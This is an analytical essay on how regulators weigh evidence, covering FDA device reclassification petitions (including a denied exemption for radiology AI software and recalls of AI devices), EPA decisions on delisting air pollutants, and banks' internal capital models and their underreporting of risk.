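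Cranial electrotherapy stimulators pass a weak current through the head. Electromedical Products International, one of their makers, petitioned for reclassification in August 2011, and an expert panel met in February 2012. According to FDA's public list of device petitions, another maker, Fisher Wallace Laboratories, asked the Commissioner a month later to investigate how the agency's device centre had handled the matter. In December 2019 FDA moved stimulators for anxiety or insomnia into class II, but kept those for depression in class III and required premarket approval for them. Fisher Wallace asked FDA to withdraw the order and convene a new panel to review all the valid scientific evidence. FDA closed that petition in August 2021, and the classifications did not change.

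FDA can split a classification like this because it classifies a device together with its intended use. The current may be equally harmless in both groups of patients, but device law also requires FDA to weigh the benefit, and a treatment that does not work is more dangerous for a severely depressed person who relies on it than for someone who sleeps poorly. A record of use in one condition may therefore be weak evidence for another.

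### How many petitions FDA receives and how long they take

Judging by their one-line descriptions, 34 petitions on FDA's list sought a different class for a device, nearly always a lower one. Another seven sought a higher class. FDA had closed 24 of the 34, after a median of about 20 months. Nineteen of those took longer than 210 days, the statutory limit for device types in automatic class III. The slowest, about blood-vessel grafts made of animal tissue, took ten and a half years. A few petitions from as long ago as 2005 have no closing date.

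| Device | Petitioner | Filed | Closed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone growth stimulators | RS Medical | March 2005 | April 2007 | Not among the types lowered since 2013 |
| Body composition analysers | Life Measurement | May 2005 | July 2007 | Denied |
| Electrodes for recording brain activity | Scientific Laboratory Products | May 2005 | July 2007 | Denied |
| Pedicle screws, certain uses | OSMA | August 2009 | June 2017 | Class II in December 2016 |
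| Cranial stimulators | Electromedical Products International | August 2011 | December 2019 | Split between class II and class III |
| Screws for the neck | OSMA | November 2011 | May 2019 | Class II in April 2019 |
| Stair-climbing wheelchairs | DEKA | November 2012 | January 2014 | Lower class in 2014 |
| Image-analysis software | Riverain Technologies | December 2013 | June 2018 | Lower class for the type in 2020 |

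In its paperwork forecast, FDA expected six petitions a year, but its list shows only 15 requests for a lower class between the start of 2013 and early 2025. Only a few of the 33 moves to a lower class since 2013 match a petition on the list. FDA appears to have started most of the others itself, so the low success rate suggested by the forecast is probably wrong. Petitions are rare and slow, and a firm may do better to wait for FDA to act.

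### The class III types left over from 1976

FDA's largest recent effort to reclassify devices on its own initiative relied heavily on their record of use. In 2009 the agency still had to decide the final class of 26 device types that were on sale before the 1976 law and had continued to reach the market through 510(k) comparisons. Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues (2023), in *Medical device risk (re)classification*, examined those decisions over the next ten years. FDA moved ten types to a lower class, kept ten in class III and split six between classes. Its expert panels' advice matched the final decision for all but one type.

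Mooghali and colleagues found no FDA decision supported by a new clinical study. FDA relied on existing information, which was often weak even for devices that doctors had used for decades, because firms could sell them without collecting better evidence.

A poor record sometimes decided a device's classification. Automated external defibrillators, which restart the heart with an electric shock, had more than 40 recalls of moderate or high risk in the three years before FDA's decision, affecting over two million devices. FDA kept them in class III, despite warnings that this could raise costs and make them harder to obtain. FDA put pumps that take over from the heart during surgery in class II because it judged that bench tests and labelling could control the risk of clots and air bubbles. It kept in class III a newer group of pumps that support a failing heart through a catheter. These had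 reached the market by comparison with the older pumps, but FDA found significant differences between the two groups and too little evidence that the newer pumps were safe.

In other cases FDA lowered the class despite a poor record. Eighteen of the 26 types had at least one recall in the two more serious grades before FDA's decision, and FDA lowered or split 12 of those 18. Balloon pumps that assist the heart had 18 recalls of the most serious grade before FDA split the type, and 69 afterwards. The increase suggests that the new controls did not remove the problems, but it does not prove that the decision was wrong, because the count is not adjusted for how many pumps hospitals used or how thoroughly manufacturers reported faults. Mooghali and colleagues recommend that FDA publicly justify any decision to lower the class of a type with serious recalls, and require two independent clinical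 studies before it convenes a panel.

### What a clean record can rule out

Even a perfect record is consistent with some risk. Suppose that each use of a product causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n uses is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the highest p compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest compatible p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

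After 300 uses without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such uses. A common device may reach that number within a few months of sales, but a rare implant may never reach it in a single country.

The rule assumes that somebody notices and reports every harm. If the manufacturer hears of only one harm in ten, the upper bound is ten times higher, and 300 uses without a report are compatible with a harm rate of about 10 percent. Manufacturers usually do not know the reporting rate, so they cannot calculate a bound from the absence of complaints. To calculate one, they need to follow a known group of patients and check on each one, as a registry or cohort study does.

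Each recorded use must also last long enough for the harm to appear. A record of metal-on-metal hip implants in their first year, for example, could provide little evidence of how many would need repeat surgery within seven years. Even thirty thousand patients followed for two years provide no evidence about failures in the fifth year.

Finally, the rule assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. A device that is safe when specialists use it may be less safe when general hospitals adopt it, and a manufacturer that changes the design starts a new record. This is especially difficult for software, because an update can change how a product behaves for every user at once.

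### Harrison.ai's petition and the recalls of AI devices

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which sells AI software for reading medical scans, asked FDA to accept a manufacturer's record in place of a review of each new product. Its petition covered four types of class II software that detect or diagnose suspicious findings on scans, or alert doctors to urgent ones. The devices would have stayed in class II, but a manufacturer that already had a 510(k) clearance for one such product could have launched others without filing a new 510(k), according to the Federal Register notice. The manufacturer would have had to monitor its products after sale, train users and publish information about how the products work. For the three detection and diagnosis types, clearance in one would have qualified a manufacturer for all three.

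The company argued that this would relieve a shortage of radiologists. Its article *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* cites a projected US shortfall of up to 42,000 by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1 percent of US diagnostic radiology tasks. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reported that the petition also argued that the special controls for the three diagnosis and detection types were "largely aligned". By this reasoning, a manufacturer that had met the controls once would know how to meet them again.

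The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones with novel designs and data sources, as well as small improvements. It also pointed out that developers had trained most imaging models only on past data, and that prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start, were still relatively scarce. The American College of Radiology wanted any exemption to cover fewer manufacturers and devices, require suitably qualified users, and give FDA more information about the exempted products, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

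FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, 161 days after the submission date given in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The median for reclassification petitions is 20 months. FDA had an unusual reason to be prompt, because a petition for this kind of exemption counts as granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days.

FDA responded in its denial letter that a clearance shows that one device is equivalent to a predicate, and may not show that the manufacturer is proficient even in the processes it used to develop that device. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, FDA had put on hold every submission under one product code for such software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of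 those manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software.

Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure. It argues that if every submission fails at first, FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. It wants FDA to accept tests of the software alone, in place of studies in which many radiologists read the same scans, and to give more weight to data from other countries. The figure does not show which side is right about the standard, because a hold might concern a dangerous error or a minor gap in the statistics. But it clearly supports FDA's narrower point that an earlier clearance does not predict an adequate next submission.

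The two sides also disagreed about whether users would notice errors. FDA may exempt a class II device if, among other things, users would readily detect any change that affected safety before it caused harm. The petition claimed that radiologists would do so by looking at the images. FDA replied that the correct diagnosis may not be known when the software gives its output. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This also weakens a record of use as evidence, since an error that nobody recognises never leads to a complaint or a recall.

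FDA suggested that manufacturers instead use predetermined change control plans, in which FDA agrees to specified software updates in advance. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said these plans did not solve the main problem, and that it would keep working with FDA on alternatives.

The recall record of AI devices gives some support to FDA's caution. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared, AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Manufacturers issued 43 percent of the recalls within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

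Lee and colleagues also estimated how long devices went without a recall, using a method that accounts for short follow-up. Without that adjustment, recent devices could exaggerate the early concentration of recalls, because a device cleared in 2023 has had no time for a late recall. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in the first year, compared with an average of about 1.2 percent a year over the next four. The early concentration therefore looks real, and a review before sale might catch problems of this kind.

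Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty. This fits RSNA's concern about the shortage of clinical trials. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Another explanation is that these companies sell far more units, so more users can find faults. The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and a company can correct an AI product through such an update without the correction appearing in the product's record.

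## Evidence from toxicity studies and exposure estimates

A record of use is little help in judging air pollution. People who live near a factory seldom know what they are breathing, and a doctor cannot usually trace a miscarriage or a cancer to one solvent in the air. A firm that wants EPA to delist an air pollutant therefore relies on estimates of the highest harmless concentration and the highest concentration that anyone near a plant is likely to breathe. The second estimate has to be well below the first.

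### How the calculation works

Methyl ethyl ketone is a solvent used in lacquers, adhesives and printing inks. In November 1996 the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, petitioned EPA to remove it from its list of hazardous air pollutants. EPA's *List of Hazardous Air Pollutants, Petition Process, Lesser Quantity Designations, Source Category* (2003) describes the main toxicity evidence, an experiment on pregnant mice. The mice spent seven hours a day breathing air that contained 0, 1,174, 2,978 or 8,906 milligrams of the solvent per cubic metre (mg/m³). At the highest dose, male fetuses weighed less and more fetuses had misaligned breastbones. The researchers saw no harm at 2,978 mg/m³, so that concentration became the "no observed adverse effect level".

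Toxicologists divide this level by uncertainty factors, usually of 3 or 10 each, to allow for unknowns. People may be more sensitive than mice, some people are more sensitive than others, and important studies may be missing. This division gives a reference concentration, an estimate of how much people could breathe every day of their lives without appreciable risk. In 1992 EPA divided 2,978 mg/m³ by 3,000 to get a reference concentration of 1 mg/m³. The 3,000 was the product of a factor of 10 for each of those three unknowns and a factor of 3 for poor data on damage where the vapour enters the body.

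The petitioners proposed 3.3 mg/m³, because EPA's 1994 guidelines allowed a factor of 3 for the difference between mice and people. EPA used an interim value of 9 mg/m³ when it proposed the delisting. For the final rule, EPA (2005) converted the mouse results into an equivalent continuous human exposure of 1,517 mg/m³ and divided that by 300 to get about 5 mg/m³. All four values rest on the same mouse study and differ because EPA's methods and judgements changed.

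The petitioners then modelled how the solvent spreads from a plant. EPA recommends three tiers of model. The first requires little data and uses pessimistic assumptions about chimneys, weather and the distance to the fence. The later tiers use more data about each site and give lower, more realistic estimates. The petitioners found 27 plants that emitted at least 200 tons a year and obtained detailed data for 21 of them. The highest annual average concentration they modelled was 1.2 mg/m³, at the entrance to a neighbouring facility in an industrial park. EPA checked the inputs and model runs for seven of the largest plants and agreed with the results. It also made the petitioners examine smaller plants. For the worst of these, a simpler model gave 0.96 mg/m³ and a detailed model gave 0.17 mg/m³.

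A hazard quotient is the exposure divided by the reference concentration. For methyl ethyl ketone it was 1.2 ÷ 5, which EPA reported as 0.2. Harm is unlikely if the quotient is below 1. If it is above 1, EPA can no longer rule out harm, although the quotient does not prove it. With the 1992 reference concentration, the quotient at the same spot would have been 1.2, so the petitioners had good reason to dispute the toxicology. But nobody lived at that entrance, and around the seven plants with the highest readings the modelled concentration fell below 0.5 mg/m³ within 175 metres of the fence.

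EPA delisted methyl ethyl ketone in December 2005, nine years after the petition.

### Gaps that did not prevent delisting

No one had tested methyl ethyl ketone in a lifetime inhalation study in animals, an inhalation study over several generations or a standard two-year cancer test. EPA used an uncertainty factor of 10 to cover the first two gaps. To assess cancer risk, it relied on short-term tests for genetic damage, nearly all of them negative, and on the structure of the molecule.

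While EPA was preparing the final rule, early results suggested that methyl isobutyl ketone, a solvent similar to methyl ethyl ketone, weakly caused cancer in rats and mice. EPA attributed this to the molecule's branched shape, which methyl ethyl ketone lacks, and three outside reviewers found the reasoning sound. Like read-across, this argument relies on similarity between chemicals, but EPA also had to explain why one similar chemical was a better guide than another.

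EPA also resolved an uncertainty about emissions in the petitioners' favor. One commenter described a plant that emitted 500 tons a year but had a permit for 2,200. A simple model predicted that emissions at the permitted rate would produce a 24-hour peak of 75 mg/m³, above the 50 mg/m³ that EPA had calculated as a possible safe level for a single day. EPA replied that a better model would most likely give a figure much closer to 10 mg/m³. That is plausible, given how much the simple models overestimate, but EPA could not check it because it could not obtain the model's inputs.

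EPA also did not count emissions from plants that did not yet exist. It had taken this position in 1996, when it delisted caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. EPA reasoned that "no substance could ever be delisted" if petitioners had to allow for every hypothetical future plant. It could revisit the decision if a large new source appeared.

EPA can revisit a decision only if it notices new emissions. In 2005 a federal appeals court ordered it to remove the solvent methyl ethyl ketone from the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register to which plants report their emissions. The register had been EPA's main source of data on the solvent. EPA said it could instead watch for increases in emissions through market figures on consumption.

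### Methanol

In March 1996, the American Forest and Paper Association (AF&PA), a trade group whose industry produced about half of US methanol emissions, petitioned EPA to delist methanol. AF&PA based its proposed safe exposure level on a 1993 study in which pregnant mice showed no harm at 1,300 mg/m³. It adjusted that figure for differences in breathing rate and body weight, which gave a human equivalent of 8,300 mg/m³, then divided by 100 for differences between species and among people to get 83 mg/m³. The highest 24-hour concentration it modelled at a plant's fence was 3.65 mg/m³, which gave a hazard quotient (exposure divided by the safe level) of about 0.04.

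EPA denied the petition in *Hazardous Air Pollutants List* (2001). It accepted that methanol was unlikely to cause cancer and found the exposure modelling generally sound, though it thought the highest exposures could be from 2 to 7 mg/m³. It objected mainly to the safe level.

Part of the objection was that AF&PA had not adjusted the mouse study's results for daily exposure time. The mice had breathed methanol for seven hours a day, whereas people near a plant might breathe it for 24 hours. Multiplying by 7/24 lowers the safe level from 83 to 24 mg/m³. AF&PA had originally proposed 24 mg/m³, but dropped the adjustment after EPA scientists suggested doing so in 1996. By 2001, EPA had decided that the adjustment was needed.

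EPA also preferred a benchmark dose to a no-effect level. Researchers find a benchmark dose by fitting a curve to the results at every dose and estimating the dose that would add a small risk, in this case 5 percent. A no-effect level depends heavily on which doses the researchers chose, and it tends to be higher in weak experiments, because a study with few animals can easily miss an effect. With both changes, the safe level fell to between 4 and 6 mg/m³. That would have made the petition hard to decide, since AF&PA's highest exposure estimate was below this range and EPA's was above it.

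A study of monkeys then made AF&PA's case much harder to argue. In October 1999, three months after EPA announced that the petition was complete, the Health Effects Institute published an experiment by Burbacher and colleagues. They had exposed female macaques to 260, 780 or 2,300 mg/m³ of methanol for two and a half hours a day before and during pregnancy, with 11 or 12 animals in each group. The exposed monkeys' pregnancies were six to eight days shorter than the controls'. Vets performed six caesarean sections on exposed monkeys and none on controls. Two infants from the highest-dose group later wasted away, and exposed male infants were slower to learn to reach for objects.

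AF&PA had five experts review the study, and they doubted that the effects were real. The researchers had run many tests, some of which would show differences by chance, and several effects did not increase with the dose. The institute's own review committee also advised caution and found no evidence of a robust effect on the infants' behaviour.

EPA's answers varied in quality. It argued that the small number of animals made the positive results "no less credible and perhaps even more credible", because small studies have less power to detect effects. This is poor statistics, because a study with low power misses many real effects, so false alarms make up a larger share of its positive results. The caesareans are also weak evidence by themselves. If six operations were distributed at random among four groups of about equal size, the control group would have none of them roughly one time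 in six.

EPA had stronger evidence on the length of pregnancy, which was significantly shorter in each of the three exposed groups than in the controls. The delay in male infants also grew with the dose, from about nine days to more than two weeks. Monkeys are a better guide to human pregnancy than mice, so ignoring the study would have been hard to justify.

EPA could not say what exposure level was safe based on the monkey study, so it estimated a range. Averaged over 24 hours, the lowest dose in the study was about 27 mg/m³. If that dose had caused harm, EPA might divide it by 10 to reach a harmless dose and by another 10 for differences among people, which gives about 0.3 mg/m³. More favourable readings of the study gave values up to about 30 mg/m³. EPA warned that a full assessment might produce a figure outside this range. But it required exposures to be below the bottom of the range,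 and AF&PA's own exposure estimate was 12 times that level.

### The court's decision

AF&PA sued, and in June 2002 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the denial. In *American Forest & Paper Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Henderson (2002) rejected the argument that EPA had relied on speculation about harm. The Clean Air Act "unambiguously" requires the petitioner to show adequate data, so EPA did not have to prove that methanol was dangerous. The monkey study suggested possible harm but could not settle the question, which was enough to keep methanol on the list.

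As what it called a "reality check", the association also pointed out that volunteers who had eaten large amounts of peaches and bananas breathed out methanol at about 3.9 mg/m³, slightly more than AF&PA's worst-case estimate at a factory fence. EPA replied that nobody had recorded whether the volunteers rinsed their mouths, so the methanol might have come from bits of fruit in their mouths rather than from their blood. The court accepted this argument and also deferred to EPA on the benchmark dose, because judges give an agency great latitude on scientific questions within its expertise. It did not need to decide whose exposure estimate was right, since both were above 0.3 mg/m³.

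### Why methyl ethyl ketone succeeded and methanol failed

The two petitions were very similar. Both relied on studies of mice exposed for seven hours a day over the same ten days of pregnancy, and both used EPA's methods to model exposure. Methyl ethyl ketone's highest 24-hour concentration, about 10 mg/m³, was higher than methanol's. Unlike methyl ethyl ketone, methanol had also undergone long-term cancer tests in mice and rats.

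The table compares the hazard quotients under different assumptions. Exposures are annual averages for methyl ethyl ketone and 24-hour averages for methanol.

| Chemical and basis for the safe level | Safe level (mg/m³) | Highest exposure (mg/m³) | Hazard quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl ethyl ketone, EPA in 1992 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Methyl ethyl ketone, petitioners | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Methyl ethyl ketone, EPA's interim value | 9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
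| Methyl ethyl ketone, EPA's final value | 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Methanol, AF&PA | 83 | 3.65 | 0.04 |
| Methanol, EPA's reworking of the mouse data | 4 to 6 | 2 to 7 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Methanol, EPA's range from the monkey data | 0.3 to 30 | 2 to 7 | 0.1 to 23 |

Methyl ethyl ketone had more room for error than methanol because estimated exposures were well below every reference concentration calculated with the newer methods. The plausible safe levels for methanol spanned a factor of 100, and the exposures fell within that range. EPA's policy, set out in the methanol denial, is that low exposure can make up for doubt about toxicity, and low toxicity can make up for doubt about exposure. Neither methanol's exposure nor its toxicity was low enough to make up for doubt about the other.

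The ambiguous monkey study cut the level of methanol that EPA would accept from at least 4 mg/m³ to 0.3 mg/m³, a larger reduction than the fixed factor of 10 applied to methyl ethyl ketone for its missing studies. Methanol might have had a better chance if nobody had done the monkey study, even though regulators would then have known less about it.

EPA considers a petition to delist a hazardous air pollutant complete only if it includes emissions data and estimates of the exposure of people nearby. In 1993 it denied a request to delist five glycol ethers, a family of solvents, because the petitioner had not measured or estimated emissions. US industry was using more than 140 million pounds of them a year. EPA left the petitioner free to try again with the missing information. In 1999 EPA accepted as complete a later petition for a single glycol ether, ethylene glycol monobutyl ether. It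 delisted the solvent in *List of Hazardous Air Pollutants, Petition Process, Lesser Quantity Designations, Source Category* (2004).

### Combustion turbines

In August 2019 six trade associations asked EPA to delist stationary combustion turbines, which burn gas or oil to generate electricity or drive machinery. Turbines emit formaldehyde and other pollutants that may cause cancer, so EPA could delist them only if every site in the category met the one-in-a-million limit on cancer risk. EPA usually tolerates up to 100 in a million when it sets emission standards.

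The petitioners calculated a maximum cancer risk of 0.76 in a million. In its 2020 review, EPA had found a maximum of 3 in a million. It had estimated that about 42,000 people faced a risk of at least one in a million, and it expected one extra case of cancer every 25 years. The petitioners argued that EPA had overestimated arsenic from oil-burning turbines, because refineries that remove sulphur from fuel to meet newer rules also remove metals. They submitted fuel tests that detected no arsenic. They also calculated that the risks of other diseases were well within EPA's limits.

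EPA's *Petition To Remove the Stationary Combustion Turbines Source Category From the List* (April 2024) denied the request. It mainly criticized the petitioners for estimating emissions almost entirely from emission factors, which are averages for a type of equipment. About half of all sources emit more than the average, so an average cannot show that every source is below a limit. EPA had asked for measurements to support the estimates, but the petitioners answered that a detailed measurement campaign was "out of the scope for this study".

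EPA then ordered companies to test 22 turbines. At a BMW factory, two turbines running on landfill gas emitted 80 and 190 times as much formaldehyde as the petition had assumed. Two at a gas compressor station emitted 18 and 31 times the assumed amount. The petition's risk figure of 0.76 left too little margin for errors of this size, because the whole category would fail the test if the true risk at the worst site were only a third higher.

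EPA found other gaps:

- The petition left out 245 of the 1,015 turbines in the category, including some owned by members of the associations that filed it.
- It counted no metal emissions from turbines that burn natural gas or landfill gas, although the tests detected some.
- It did not show that oil-burning turbines had to use low-sulphur fuel. The turbine site with the highest cancer risk in EPA's review had a permit for fuel with 100 times the sulphur of the cleanest diesel.
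- At two plants, EPA's usual allowance for short bursts of pollution gave a hazard quotient above 1. The petitioners used a smaller allowance there and did not justify it to EPA's satisfaction.
- It did not say whether companies could remove their pollution controls after a delisting.

The last point is in some tension with the methyl ethyl ketone decision, in which EPA declined to consider whether existing plants would emit more after delisting. The two cases fall under different provisions, and removing a known control is less speculative than a general increase in use. Still, the turbine petitioners had to answer a question about the future that the makers of methyl ethyl ketone had largely avoided.

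The petitioners had some grounds for complaint. EPA was still identifying turbines after they filed, and its 2020 review had also underestimated formaldehyde at some sites. They also could not ask EPA to delist only the cleanest turbines. EPA had proposed delisting four groups of turbines in 2004, but a court ruled in 2007 that EPA must delist all or none of a category that emits carcinogens. A few turbines burning landfill gas could therefore keep hundreds of cleaner ones on the list. These problems do not explain why the petitioners declined to measure emissions when EPA asked them to.

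### Proving a negative

AF&PA's complaint about speculation reflects a broader objection that the law requires companies to prove a negative. No experiment can show that a chemical never harms anyone, and there is always another species to test or another effect to look for. EPA says it will not delist a substance merely because it cannot conclude that emissions will cause harm. A company can therefore lose even if nobody has shown that its product hurts people at the levels they breathe.

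EPA replies that the Act requires "adequate" data showing that harm may not "reasonably" be anticipated, not certainty, so EPA has to judge how serious each uncertainty is. In practice, the petitioner has to prove that the highest likely exposure is below a stated number. Evidence can support a claim this limited, and the makers of methyl ethyl ketone supported it without a cancer test.

This reply is more convincing for the turbines than for methanol, because the turbine owners could have measured their own emissions. AF&PA had not created the doubt about methanol and could not remove it by argument. It would probably have needed a larger study of pregnant monkeys, which might have taken years and might have confirmed the harm. EPA denied both petitions "with prejudice", which means it will reject any new petition on the same subject that lacks substantial new information or analysis.

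Some critics wanted EPA to be stricter. One commenter on methyl ethyl ketone argued that the precautionary principle required EPA to resolve every uncertainty in favour of more protection. Applied literally, that would have kept the solvent on the list because studies were missing, even if people breathed very little of it. EPA instead added a safety factor for each gap and then checked whether a margin of safety remained. This approach is more useful because petitioners can see which uncertainties could change the decision.

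## Evidence from a firm's own risk models

EPA checked the petitioners' exposure models before relying on them and made the final decision on what level of exposure was safe. Bank regulators have delegated more to firms. In many countries, large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and a formula turns those estimates directly into a capital requirement. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks usually find capital more expensive than borrowing, so a bank gains from a low estimate of its own risk.

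### How an estimate becomes a requirement

The first international capital rules, Basel I, sorted loans into broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks use their own models. The weight then depended on the bank's estimates of the borrower's probability of default, the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, and the amount outstanding at that time, as Plosser and Santos explain in a presentation of *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*. The bank multiplies the loan by its risk weight and must hold capital of at least 8 percent of the result.

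The formula for company loans first estimates how many similar borrowers would default in a very bad year, one that only one year in a thousand would exceed:

bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

PD is the bank's estimate of the probability of default in an ordinary year. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and the rules set it between 0.12 and 0.24. The formula then subtracts PD, because banks should cover ordinary losses in other ways. It multiplies the result by the share of the loan lost in a default and by an adjustment for the loan's length.

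Suppose a bank lends a company $10 million for two and a half years and expects to lose 45 percent of it if the company defaults. If the bank puts the probability of default at 1.5 percent a year, the bad-year rate is 16.9 percent. Subtracting 1.5 leaves 15.4 percent, and 45 percent of that is 6.9 percent. Multiplying by about 1.22 to adjust for the loan's length gives 8.4 percent of the loan, or $845,000. The table shows what happens if the bank lowers only its estimate of the probability of default.

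| Estimated default probability | Bad-year default rate | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 16.9% | 106% | $845,000 |
| 1.0% | 14.0% | 92% | $739,000 |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 70% | $557,000 |

Cutting the estimate from 1.5 to 0.5 percent reduces the required capital by about a third. Under Basel I, the bank would have needed $800,000 of capital for this loan however safe the borrower was. That gave banks a reason to lend to the riskiest borrowers in each group, who paid the highest interest. The models were meant to remove this incentive, but they do so only if banks estimate risk honestly and with reasonable accuracy.

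### Testing the estimates

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested them with data on individual loans in Germany, where banks adopted the models at different times. In their earlier working paper, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. In the example above, errors of that size would reduce the capital the bank needs by between $106,000 and $288,000. The published paper adds that banks underreported risk more when they gained more by doing so.

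Germany introduced Basel II shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, so an unexpected recession could explain some of the error. But a recession should also have affected estimates for loans that remained under the traditional rules, where a low estimate did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study of the German credit register, found no such error in those estimates. The comparison is limited because it covers only one country, and the banks that adopted models tended to be larger and may have had different borrowers.

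*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the default probabilities that banks in the United States reported for the same borrower in a syndicated loan, which several banks share. These estimates should match, but banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being optimistic. The effect was larger for big, risky and opaque loans, where a regulator would find it harder to prove an estimate wrong. In the 2014 version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the difference in default probability reached 1 percentage point across a whole loan portfolio.

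This method shows that banks disagree, but not which of them is right, because it does not compare their estimates with later defaults. It also covers only syndicated loans, which are mostly large loans to companies. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, examined such loans at nine large US banks and also found that default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the others'. Much of the disagreement may therefore be honest error. The two findings are compatible, since a bank whose estimates are average over several years could still lower them when it runs short of capital.

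Regulators can check trading losses much sooner than loan losses, because a trading portfolio gains or loses money every day. Banks report a "value-at-risk", the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity fell. In the first draft, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2014), a fall of one standard deviation in equity led to three times as many exceptions.

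Turbulent markets might cause both problems at once, by draining a bank's equity and producing losses that a model fitted to calmer years did not predict. Consistent with this, the effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under strain. To address this alternative explanation, Begley and his co-authors used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. Banks' behaviour changed with the benefit, which market turbulence alone would not easily explain.

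### Approval, back-testing and floors

Banks need a regulator's approval before they can use a model to set their capital. Approval lets the regulator inspect the data and methods, but the German results suggest that it does not prevent estimates from being too low.

Regulators also back-test models by comparing their predictions with later results. In the system that Begley and colleagues describe in a presentation of their paper, capital for trading risk equals value-at-risk times a multiplier that depends on the past year's exceptions, which are days when losses exceeded value-at-risk. The multiplier is 3 for up to four exceptions, 3.4 for five, and a maximum of 4 for ten or more. A bank with an accurate model should expect two or three exceptions in 250 trading days.

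The penalty offsets moderate underreporting but is weak against severe underreporting. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution and it reports only 75 percent of its true value-at-risk. It should expect about ten exceptions a year, which would raise its multiplier to 4. Its requirement would then be 4 × 0.75 = 3 times its true value-at-risk, the same as an honest bank's. A bank that reports half its true value-at-risk should expect about 30 exceptions, but its multiplier would also stop at 4, leaving its requirement a third lower than an honest bank's. The regulator would have to use another sanction, such as withdrawing approval for the model. Either bank would also hold less capital than an honest bank at first, because the multiplier rises only after the exceptions have occurred.

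Exceptions don't always mean a bank has underreported its risk. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* describes the quarter of 2025 in which new US tariffs unsettled markets. US banks earned record trading revenue but also had the most exceptions since 2021, and JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more in capital for market risk. The penalty applies whether a bank was dishonest or just failed to foresee a shock. This is defensible because the bank's capital has to cover the loss in either case.

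A floor limits how much capital a bank can save by using models. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, agreed that a bank's total modelled risk-weighted assets should be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the standard weights. EU law phases this floor in from 50 percent in 2025 to the full level in 2030, and Britain scheduled its own version to start in January 2027. If all of a bank's loans were like the one in the example and had a standard weight of 100 percent, the full floor would raise the capital for the lowest estimate from $557,000 to $580,000 and would not affect the middle estimate. A floor therefore prevents extreme savings, but a bank can still save a lot by underestimating its risk.

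In March 2026 the Fed and two other US agencies proposed going further by no longer using banks' internal models for credit risk. The largest US banks now calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with models, and must meet the stricter result. The proposal would replace this with a single calculation, which would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

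The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would keep banks' own models for trading risk, with a standard method as a fallback. The models would have to measure expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of value-at-risk, which shows how often losses exceed a threshold but not by how much. A bank can therefore have an acceptable value-at-risk while holding investments with a small chance of a huge loss. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules that month, as Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026).

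### When banks contest the Fed's model

The Fed also uses its own models of bank losses to set an additional requirement, the stress capital buffer. It projects how each large bank would fare in a severe hypothetical recession. The buffer is the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, both as percentages of risk-weighted assets. The minimum is 2.5 percent. For example, a bank whose ratio would fall from 14 to 10.5 percent, and whose planned dividends come to 0.8 percent, would need a buffer of 4.3 percent.

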